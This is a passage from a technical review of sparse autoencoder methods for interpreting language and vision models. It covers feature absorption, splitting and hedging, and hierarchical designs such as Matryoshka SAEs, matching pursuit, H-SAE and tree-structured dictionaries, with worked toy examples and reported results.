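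The letter and digit latents raised the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave other digits much less weight. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to how the model's input is cut into tokens. Two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token, so the token after a digit token is probably not another digit. The split therefore reflects a difference that helps the model predict text.

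"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", with similar features in tight clusters. A small dictionary would then summarise each cluster with one latent, so choosing the exact size would matter less. But the paper also found that the relationship between dictionaries of different sizes was "more complex than a tree", because latents in one dictionary both split and merged to form the latents of a larger one.

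Splitting lowers the loss for much the same reason as absorption. Suppose every input with the parent feature also has exactly one of its children. For example, every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or some other mark. If the dictionary has one latent per child, and each of these latents includes the parent's direction, the parent latent never needs to fire. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats this as a defect because no latent is left for punctuation in general, and that may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

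Some splits are harmless. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Each is easy to interpret, and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the main latent still appears to cover the whole category, so the cases it misses are much harder to notice.

A strong sparsity penalty can also push a dictionary towards the parent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this happens if k children of one parent are active at once and α sets the size of what each child adds. Using only the parent latent costs one unit of the penalty λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. Using a latent for each child costs kλ and leaves no error. The parent is therefore cheaper if λ is greater than

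α²k/(k − 1)

With two active children and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With only one active child there is no threshold, because the child latent costs the same as the parent latent and leaves less error. (Zhang calls the collapse of children into their parent "absorption" too, although it is close to the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues found.)

Zhang tested this prediction on SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, using families of concepts from WordNet. The gap between parent and child decoder directions followed the predicted order. On held-out families at layer 11, the partial correlation was −0.91, well outside the range for randomly regrouped families. So whether a dictionary contains the general concept or the specific ones depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

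### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for the features, a latent mixes in part of any correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

The 100 inputs from before show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent. If its direction is p, the reconstruction is perfect on 75 inputs and has a squared error of 1 on each of the other 25, for a total of 25. Tilting the direction to about 0.96p + 0.29c raises the error on each of the 75 inputs from 0 to 0.08 but lowers it on each of the other 25 from 1 to 0.45, so the total falls to about 17.4. A stronger sparsity penalty does not remove the tilt, because the latent fires on the same 100 inputs either way.

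Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data where a child feature was present on 20% of its parent's inputs. The latent mixed the two features, with a child component about a quarter the size of its parent component. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative component of the other.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
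| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Child's part in the parent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been carrying parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. They looked at decoders because absorption, at least in their toy model, changes only the parent's encoder.

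In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it didn't reach zero at any width. In a separate test, a single latent added to an SAE of 8,192 came to respond to links to CSS files (which control the look of a web page) in HTML code. Of the old latents, one for "rel", the HTML attribute that these links use, lost the most of the new latent's direction. CSS files are only one of the things "rel" can link to, so the "rel" latent seems to be a parent that had included part of its child.

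No choice of width avoids both faults, because a narrow dictionary blends the child concept into the parent (hedging) and a wide one removes the child from the parent (absorption). Matryoshka SAEs, which train dictionaries of several widths nested inside one another, reduce absorption but have more hedging in their narrow inner levels.

### Composition

SAEs also combine unrelated features. In one experiment in *Broken Latents*, a series of tests on toy models, an SAE had eight latents for four independent features. It used one of the spare latents to represent a combination of two features, and the separate latents for those two did not activate when the combined latent did. As in the "blue circle" example, this meant one active latent instead of two.

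In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries find new features or only recombine old ones. They define canonical units as a set of parts that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They call a latent novel if adding it improves the reconstruction, because it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE now adds it twice. They call these latents reconstruction latents and use them to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

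Testing every combination would take too long, so latents were sorted by cosine similarity. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE were novel compared with the 768 in the smaller one. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the larger one's on inputs where this latent fired, and 0.48 higher on other inputs. Small SAEs therefore leave out some content, rather than just representing it in coarser categories.

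Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE described each of their directions with about four of its own 2,304 "meta-latents". For example:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
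| --- | --- |
| Albert Einstein | scientists, German, fame, "starts with E" |
| Rugby | sport, Ireland, "starts with R" |
| Android | operating systems, phones, cities in California |

The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

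This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist entirely of those parts, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-latents may not be basic units either, since the meta-SAE is also trained to give sparse descriptions and can form blends too. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains both SAEs together and penalises latents that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct, to try to prevent blends.

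A meta-SAE also mixes hierarchy with other kinds of relation. "Scientists" is a general category that contains Einstein, "starts with E" is a fact about his name, and Californian cities are only associated with Android. The meta-SAE returns all of these as a flat list of directions to be added together, so a person has to work out afterwards which ones are parent categories.

### Defect or real levels

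Researchers disagree about what splitting reveals. If the model has a general feature and the dictionary breaks it up, splitting is a defect of the method. But the model might represent a subject at several levels of detail, and dictionaries of different sizes might each capture one level.

Bricken and colleagues found some evidence that the model itself represents concepts at different levels. Their smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger dictionary had a latent for "the" in machine learning writing, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. SAE training didn't use these effects on the output, so the match between where each latent fires and what it predicts must come from the model. But the same match would appear if the model added a direction for mathematical "the" to a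 direction for machine learning, and the SAE combined them into one latent. The result shows that the model distinguishes the two contexts, but not that it has a separate unit for each level.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting is no evidence that a network lacks hierarchies and poor evidence of how it organises them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) provides some experimental support for the view that the method causes splitting. As the dictionary grew, the F1 score of the best latent for words starting with "a" fell, then rose again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same sparsity as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents may cause most splitting. Comparisons between dictionary sizes can therefore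 mislead if sparsity also changes.

Shi and colleagues note that a blended latent can still describe the model correctly, because the model may itself merge features that usually occur together. Determining whether the model merges the features or only the dictionary does requires evidence about the model, as well as about how well the dictionary reconstructs its activations.

The "short" experiment provides that kind of evidence. Removing the S direction from the "short" latent also removed its effect on spelling, so the model was using a general S direction that the dictionary had merged into a specific latent. The error in this case was in the dictionary, although the experiment covers only one latent in one SAE. A similar test for base64 would remove the component that the three base64 latents share. If the model then stopped predicting base64 after letters, digits and encoded text, it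 would have been using a general base64 feature that the larger dictionary had lost.

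## Dictionaries trained at several levels of detail

In the example with p and c, the SAE could stop its parent latent from firing on the child inputs without losing accuracy. Several methods are designed to remove the incentive to do this by changing how the SAE reconstructs activations. They require a rough reconstruction from a few latents as well as a full one, or they build the reconstruction step by step. These methods encourage general and specific latents to coexist, but none records which specific latent belongs under which general one.

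### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next like a Russian doll. The smallest dictionary might be the first 2,048 latents on the list, the next the first 6,144, and the largest the whole list. Each of these prefixes has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. The encoder runs only once, and the reconstruction from the first m latents is

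x̂ₘ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + b_dec

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i and wᵢ is its decoder direction. The loss adds up the squared errors for all the prefix sizes in a set M:

L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux, with the sum running over every m in M

L_aux is an extra term from Gao and colleagues that stops latents from becoming permanently inactive. The latents at the start of the list are used in every reconstruction, so training pushes them to represent content that many inputs share. Latents near the end affect only the larger reconstructions, so they can represent more specific content.

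In the earlier example, 75 inputs had activation p and 25 had p + c. Suppose there are two prefixes, and the smaller one contains only the parent latent. If the parent fires on all 100 inputs, the small prefix outputs p every time, which leaves a squared error of 1 on each of the 25 child inputs, or 25 in total. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, the small prefix outputs zero on those 25 inputs, and the squared error is ‖p + c‖² = 2 on each, or 50 in total. The full dictionary is exact in both cases, so the summed squared error is 25 without absorption and 50 with it. Avoiding absorption requires 25 more activations, but if each activation adds a penalty of λ, the total loss is still lower without absorption whenever λ is below 1.

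This only works if a prefix boundary separates the parent from the child. If both latents were in the smallest prefix, the absorbing dictionary would be exact at every level, so the extra loss terms would not discourage it. The researcher chooses the boundaries before training, without knowing where the network's general concepts end and its specific ones begin.

The small prefix can also cause hedging, because it has no latent for the child. In the example, tilting the parent's direction from p to about 0.99p + 0.16c lowers the summed error from 25 to about 20.9. The small prefix then reconstructs p + c more accurately, but makes small errors on the 75 inputs that contain only p. The tilt is smaller than in an SAE with a single latent, where the best direction was 0.96p + 0.29c, because tilting the parent away from p now also increases the full dictionary's error.

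### Results in language models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial activations built from a tree of 20 features, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. A standard SAE turned off the parent latents when their children were active, while the Matryoshka SAE kept them on. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true feature directions, with only small overlaps.

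The next example uses a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had a latent that fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "her", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had a latent for each name and also kept a general latent that still fired on both. This is a single family of concepts, chosen as an illustration, but it shows that a large dictionary can keep its general latents.

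The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The closest comparison is with a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to another. The Matryoshka SAEs used the same rule. The first-letter test of Chanin and colleagues gave the following results when an average of 40 latents were active:

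| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about nine tenths, while reconstruction worsened by two percentage points. Bussmann and colleagues expected some loss, since absorption lets a dictionary reconstruct more with fewer active latents. When they put the reconstructions back into Gemma, the difference in how well Gemma predicted text became small at higher L0.

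The first-letter test probably favours this method. There are only 26 first letters and each is common, so their latents have a good chance of being among the first 2,048, while latents for single words come later. A rarer general concept might be in the same group as its children, where it would have less protection from absorption.

Other tests used concepts unrelated to spelling. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, across 35 tasks covering professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level and beat all six alternative designs when few latents were active.

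Two tests of concept erasure gave larger differences. In the first, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which nurses are always women, and then delete the latents that encode gender. If the SAE has isolated gender, the classifier should get better at recognising the profession. In the second, they delete the latents for one class and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs scored well above every alternative on both tests. These results matter more for interpretability than the absorption rate does, because they show that deleting latents can remove a concept without removing much else.

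Matryoshka latents also share less content with each other. A meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in a BatchTopK dictionary's directions but 42% in a Matryoshka dictionary's. In a small model trained on chess, however, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board state about as well as other SAEs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0.

### How much depends on the settings

Bussmann and colleagues varied the number of prefixes and their weights in training. With three prefixes instead of five, reconstruction improved but absorption got worse. With ten, absorption improved slightly, but the reconstructions became much less useful for Gemma's predictions and the latents became harder to explain. When each prefix was weighted in proportion to the number of latents it added, Gemma's predictions from the reconstructions were about as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption and the removal of gender-type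 biases got worse.

An ordinary SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with one prefix. The researcher decides how many levels a Matryoshka SAE has and how strongly to enforce them, so finding five groups of latents in one, from broad to narrow, is not evidence that Gemma has five levels of concepts.

In another variant, each group of latents learned only from the error of its own prefix. In the example with p and c, the full dictionary's error would no longer affect the parent latent, which would return to 0.96p + 0.29c. The variant had less absorption at low L0 but did worse on probing and on removing biases. This fits the idea that early latents pick up parts of later ones if nothing corrects them, although the experiment did not measure hedging directly.

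### Remaining faults and attempts to fix them

A Matryoshka SAE may also drop specific concepts too easily. In an ordinary SAE, Zhang's threshold for dropping k active children in favour of their parent was α²k/(k − 1), where α is the size of what each child adds. If Matryoshka training fixes the parent in the first prefix, the parent is already active, and each child is worth keeping only if the error it removes, α², exceeds the penalty it adds, λ. The threshold therefore falls to α². For two active children with α = 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The argument is a heuristic and assumes that the first latent matches the parent exactly, but Zhang reports seeing the predicted shift on artificial data. A sparsity setting that preserves specific concepts in an ordinary SAE could then lose them in a Matryoshka SAE.

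Later prefixes also contain everything in the earlier ones. *SAE++* (2026) argues that a mistaken concept in an early prefix can therefore carry over into every larger one. Its alternative, designed for models that handle both images and text, trains the second level on the decoder directions of the first, much as a meta-SAE does.

Another problem is that two training runs may produce different general latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tries to make them more consistent by carrying a core of useful latents from one run to the next. After each run, the method scores each latent in the smallest prefix by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how much a change along its direction would affect Gemma-2-2B's prediction loss. It keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. The next run keeps the encoder directions of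 those latents frozen and relearns everything else from scratch.

After seven runs, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. New SAEs trained with this core matched or outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, especially absorption and RAVEL, a test of whether one can change a single attribute of an entity without changing the others. But at the lowest L0, the latents became much harder to explain in words.

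A control run with 197 random encoder directions almost stopped using them, which is good evidence that the selected directions are useful for reconstruction but weaker evidence that they are natural parts of Gemma. The seventh run received its core from the sixth, so a latent that survived both was not discovered twice independently. Freezing the encoder direction still lets a latent's threshold and decoder direction change, so the "same" latent can behave differently in two SAEs.

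The method is widely used despite these problems. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the training loss for Gemma Scope 2, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, includes a Matryoshka term for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Nesting the number of active latents

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same name for a different kind of nesting. They studied CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared space. Every level of their SAE can use the whole dictionary, but each level allows a different number of active latents. The first reconstruction uses only the strongest few latents on that image, and each later one doubles the allowance. The loss is

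L(x) = α₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + α₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + αₕ‖x − x̂ₕ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the kᵢ strongest latents. They tried equal weights, and also weights that fall steadily from h for the sparsest level to 1 for the least sparse.

The sets of active latents are nested, because the 16 strongest latents on an image are always among the 32 strongest, but the nesting differs between images. A latent for "dog" could be the strongest on one photograph and the fortieth strongest on another, so no latent is permanently assigned to the most general level, unlike the first 2,048 latents in the design of Bussmann and colleagues.

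The two designs also have opposite effects on the example with p and c. Suppose the levels allow one and two active latents. The absorbing dictionary reconstructs p + c exactly with one latent, so it has no error at either level. The dictionary of correct features, {p, c}, is exact with two latents but has an error of 1 on each of the 25 child inputs when it can use only one. The summed loss is 0 for the absorbing dictionary and 25 for the correct one. Nesting the number of active latents should therefore encourage absorption in cases like this. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not test for absorption in their main experiments.

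The results do show a good balance of accuracy and sparsity. On ImageNet photographs, the version with falling weights left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, with 83% of its latents at zero. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty left 0.4% unexplained, with 65% at zero. But the version with falling weights has 6,144 latents, so the 17% that are active amount to more than 1,000 per image, while the CLIP activation has only 768 dimensions. An accurate reconstruction is much less surprising with that many latents, and 1,000 is too many for a person to read through to understand one image.

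As evidence of hierarchy, they report that reconstruction kept improving when they started with the strongest latents on each image and gradually added more, whereas TopK SAEs trained with k = 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after k latents. This is useful because one trained SAE can serve at many levels of sparsity. But the improvement follows from training on many values of k, and it would also occur if the strongest latents were specific and the weaker ones general. Showing that the levels run from coarse to fine concepts would require checking what the latents mean, and their naming procedure found valid names for about 140 of the 6,144.

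### Matching pursuit

A third approach changes the encoder. An ordinary SAE scores every latent against the original activation at once, so overlapping latents can all claim the same content. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks latents one at a time. All directions have length one, and the encoder works as follows:

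1. Set the remainder r to the activation x, after subtracting a learned bias.
2. Take the dot product of r with every direction in the dictionary and pick the latent j with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the strength of latent j, and subtract the same multiple of its direction from r.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of steps.

In the "blue circle" example, the activation was (3, 4.1) and the scores were 3 for "blue", 4.1 for "circle" and 5.08 for "blue circle". Matching pursuit picks "blue circle" and subtracts 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves a remainder of about (−0.048, 0.036). The scores are now −0.048 for "blue", 0.036 for "circle" and zero for "blue circle". The encoder gives "circle" a strength of only 0.036 because subtracting "blue circle" removed almost all of the activation.

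Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the selected dot product, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active latents after training. Later choices also depend on earlier ones, so the encoder can detect features that no single linear readout of x would find.

### Conditional orthogonality

Costa and colleagues designed this encoder for a particular kind of geometry, which they call conditional orthogonality. Suppose each direction Dᵢ in a dictionary belongs to a level ℓ(i) of a hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

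Dᵢ·Dⱼ = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Directions at different levels must be at right angles, while directions at the same level may overlap. So the directions for "dog" and "cat" could overlap with each other, but neither could overlap with the direction for "animal".

Costa and colleagues present this definition as a paraphrase of the theorem by Park and colleagues, but it differs in two ways. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the step from "animal" (4, 0) to "mammal" (4, 4) is (0, 4), which is at right angles to "animal", but the vector for "mammal" itself is not. A dictionary could satisfy the definition if its lower levels stored such steps instead of whole concepts. The definition also covers every pair of directions at different levels, including pairs from unrelated branches, whereas the theorem concerns related concepts in the final layer.

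The algorithm guarantees less than the definition requires. Costa and colleagues prove that after each step the remainder is at right angles to the direction just chosen, but the next direction chosen need not be at right angles to it. In the example, the second choice, "circle", has a cosine of 0.8 with "blue circle". After that step the remainder is (−0.048, 0), which is no longer at right angles to "blue circle". A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit would correct for all the earlier choices, but Costa and colleagues use the simpler algorithm. They report that the remainder usually stays nearly at right angles to every direction chosen so far.

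### Tests on artificial data and vision models

Costa and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built to have conditional orthogonality. Of the 20 features, 11 were parents, and three of those had three children each. The standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but made sibling directions point partly away from each other. Only the matching pursuit SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels.

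Hedging could explain the problem with siblings. If a parent latent includes a little of all three children, on an input with only one child it also adds some of the other two, which the child's latent has to subtract. The directions of the three siblings would then contain negative amounts of one another.

Costa and colleagues made features at the same level increasingly similar. At low to moderate similarity, the matching pursuit SAE still recovered the relations both within and between levels. At high similarity it recovered both less well, and eventually it kept the levels separate at the expense of the relations within them. The data matched the method's assumption, so the experiment shows that the method works when that assumption holds, but not that trained networks satisfy it.

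They then trained SAEs on four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. In all four, matching pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives at the same number of active latents. They also measured how much directions overlap, using the largest total overlap between one direction and a group of others. The matching pursuit dictionaries had more overlap as a whole than the ordinary ones, but the latents active together on an image had less. The encoder seems to select well-separated latents from a dictionary with many similar entries.

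A further experiment used images and captions from the COCO dataset. Most latents in the ordinary SAEs responded almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text, even though CLIP puts both in one space. Many latents in the matching pursuit SAE responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to images or text, and the remainder contains the concepts they share. Some late latents may instead only correct small errors, which could occur with either kind of input. Checking whether a latent responds to an image and its own caption, but not to mismatched pairs, would help distinguish these explanations.

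### A conflicting result on GPT-2

SAEs that reconstruct activations better can still do worse on absorption. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared matching pursuit, Matryoshka and plain TopK SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents each. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions of any method tested, but it did significantly worse than TopK on both feature splitting and absorption. Its latents also overlapped with each other more than TopK's did and were harder to explain in words, especially when many were active. The Matryoshka SAEs did well on both splitting and absorption.

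The example with p and c suggests why. If the dictionary contains p and (p + c)/√2, their scores on the input p + c are 1 and about 1.41. Matching pursuit picks the combined latent, which reconstructs the input exactly, so the parent latent doesn't fire. The dictionary {p, c} also reconstructs this input exactly, but needs two steps. The training loss therefore doesn't favour the correct features, and it is lower for the absorbing dictionary if the encoder has only one step. Similarly, a latent for the word "short" could remove the "starts with S" content before the general latent could fire.

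The comparison is not conclusive. Cao and colleagues were proposing a competing method, and they trained every SAE with the same learning rate and batch size, which may not suit matching pursuit. They also fixed only the maximum number of latents the matching pursuit SAE could use, so they had to compare it at whatever average L0 it reached. Costa and colleagues say they built it to study a particular kind of structure, not to offer a better SAE in general.

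Both papers report that matching pursuit reconstructs well and that its dictionaries contain many overlapping directions. They disagree about absorption, but one result comes from artificial data that fits the method's assumptions and the other comes from GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is more relevant for anyone who wants general latents that fire reliably in language models, and it favours Matryoshka SAEs.

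## Dictionaries with an explicit tree of features

A Matryoshka SAE can contain latents for dogs and poodles without recording that the poodle latent is a child of the dog latent. Other methods record these parent-child links. Some set the links before or during training, and others infer them from a trained dictionary.

### A small dictionary under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, including Park, 2025) bases an SAE architecture on the geometry described by Park and colleagues. The hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, stores the vector for "dog" separately from the differences between that vector and the vectors for particular breeds. It has an ordinary top-level dictionary, which might contain "dog", and a much smaller SAE attached to each latent in that dictionary. The latents in the small SAE under "dog",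 called sublatents, might represent breeds.

H-SAE processes an activation x in four steps:

1. The top-level encoder scores every parent latent and keeps the k highest.
2. For each parent j that it keeps, a matrix Aⱼ compresses x to four or eight numbers.
3. The small SAE under parent j scores its sublatents on these numbers and keeps only the highest.
4. A matrix Bⱼ expands the result back to the size of x, and the decoder adds it to the parent's own contribution.

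The full reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ (zⱼwⱼ + Bⱼ·SAEⱼ(Aⱼx)), with the sum running over the k active parents

where zⱼ is the strength of parent j and wⱼ is its direction. A sublatent cannot fire without its parent, because the small SAE runs only when the parent is active. Keeping one sublatent per parent also builds in the assumption that kinds of the same thing exclude each other. But nothing forces the sublatent's step to be at right angles to the parent, so a good H-SAE isn't evidence for that part of the theory.

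The design takes little compute to run. Most of an SAE's compute goes to scoring the latents, which takes one multiplication per latent for each dimension of the activation. Gemma 2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so scoring 16,384 parents takes about 38 million multiplications. With k = 32, 16 sublatents per parent and four compressed dimensions, the small SAEs add only about 0.6 million, because only 32 of them run. A flat dictionary with the same total of 278,528 latents would need about 640 million.

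The main part of the training loss is the squared error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the squared error of the parents' reconstruction alone. Without the second term, a parent could do nothing except turn its small SAE on and off. In the example with p and c, the parent can fire on the input p + c while a sublatent adds c. The sublatent doesn't take up one of the k places, so turning the parent off no longer frees one. Absorption is still possible if the top level has a spare latent, because giving that latent the direction (p + c)/√2 removes the error of the parents' reconstruction on those inputs and slightly lowers the loss.

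Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. H-SAEs reconstructed the activations much better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. One with 64 sublatents per parent matched a standard SAE that took four times as much compute to run. Part of the gain may come from a looser sparsity limit, since an H-SAE with k = 32 can use 32 parents and 32 sublatents at once.

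H-SAE showed less absorption than the standard SAEs on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 latents appeared in only one of the two sets for H-SAE, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. H-SAE therefore shares slightly more latents between the two languages.

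The evidence that the links are meaningful is mostly examples. One parent fires on words about marriage and has sublatents for divorce and engagement. A "Bay Area" parent has a sublatent for Stanford. These groupings are sensible, but divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. A link in H-SAE seems to mean something looser, such as "a more specific thing within this topic". Even that may not hold for image models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that H-SAE's sublatents in those models were hardly ever more specific than their parents.

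### Learning the links during training

H-SAE fixes its links before training starts, and every parent gets the same number of children, whether it represents dogs or days of the week. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let the links change. They train four SAEs together on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and use the feature splitting between them as a tree. Each latent in a larger SAE has at most one parent in the next smaller one. (They call the method HSAE, which is easy to confuse with H-SAE, and the result a "feature forest".)

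Training alternates between updating the SAEs for 5,000 steps with the links fixed and reassigning each latent to the parent whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

Two additions to the training tie parents to their children. One is a penalty:

ρ‖f_p(x) − Σ f_c(x)‖²

Here f_p(x) is the parent's contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction (its strength times its direction), the sum adds up its children's contributions to the larger one, and ρ is 0.01. The other addition is a random swap. When computing the smaller SAE's error, the method occasionally replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's, at a rate of 5%. (The formula in the paper has this probability the wrong way round, but the text treats the swaps as the exception.)

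In the feature forest, children replace their parent, whereas in H-SAE they add to it. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent p, and the larger one splits it into p and (p + c)/√2. On the input p + c, the parent contributes p and the active child contributes p + c, so the penalty is ρ times the squared length of c, which is zero only if the child adds no detail. A strong penalty therefore discourages the detail that the larger dictionary is meant to add, and Luo and colleagues found that raising ρ too far made reconstruction worse.

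The table compares the forest with SAEs trained independently and then linked by the same similarity rule. It gives the probability that a parent fires when its child does, averaged over all linked pairs, with about 50 active latents per SAE.

| Source of activations | Feature forest | Independent SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
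| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

Training the links together with the latents helps. In a true kind-of relation, the parent should fire whenever the child does, but in Qwen3-4B it fails to fire about two thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the remaining mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

They also predicted that a parent fires whenever at least one of its children does, and counted how often this was wrong. At layer 13 of Gemma, the count was 36.1 for independent SAEs and 21.3 for the forest. Removing the penalty raised the forest's count to 29.7, while removing the swaps raised it to about 22.2, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The forest also had about half the absorption of an independent SAE at 16,384 latents, although Luo and colleagues hadn't designed it to reduce absorption.

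Some of their evidence that the model itself contains a hierarchy is weaker. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the inputs on which sibling latents fire lie close together. They take this as a sign that the hierarchy is present in the model's own geometry. But the method picks siblings whose encoder directions are similar to the same parent's. Latents with similar encoder directions fire on similar activations, so some clustering would appear even if the model had no hierarchy.

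### Children that need an active parent

Cao and colleagues put the whole tree into a single dictionary. Their Tree SAE divides its latents into two or four layers (of the dictionary, not the network), and each latent can have a parent in any earlier layer. If f_c(x) is the strength that the encoder computes for a child, its final strength is

f*_c(x) = f_c(x) if f*_p(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

where f*_p(x) is the parent's final strength. One inactive latent therefore silences the whole branch below it. Latents without a parent in the dictionary can fire freely.

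The training loss is cumulative, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the first layer must also reconstruct the activation on its own. The gate turns the child off whenever the parent is off, so neither can help reconstruct the input p + c unless the parent fires. With the gate alone, the parent could still fire very weakly while the child supplied all of p + c. The cumulative loss discourages this because the first layer's squared error on that input would be nearly 2, compared with 1 if the parent fired fully.

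Because of gating, a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training and may end up dead, meaning that it never fires. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead children to new parents every few thousand steps. For each parent, they add up the training loss on the inputs where it fires and call the total its capacity. To decide how many children each parent should have, they assign children one at a time, always to the parent that would have the most capacity per child.

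For example, suppose two parents have capacities of 12 and 5, and there are three children to place. The first child goes to the larger parent. The second goes there too, because that parent would still have a capacity of 6 per child, which is more than 5. A third child would reduce this to 4, so it goes to the smaller parent. The rule depends only on where there is error left to remove, so any relation in meaning between a child and its parent has to develop afterwards, as the child learns to improve on the parent's reconstruction.

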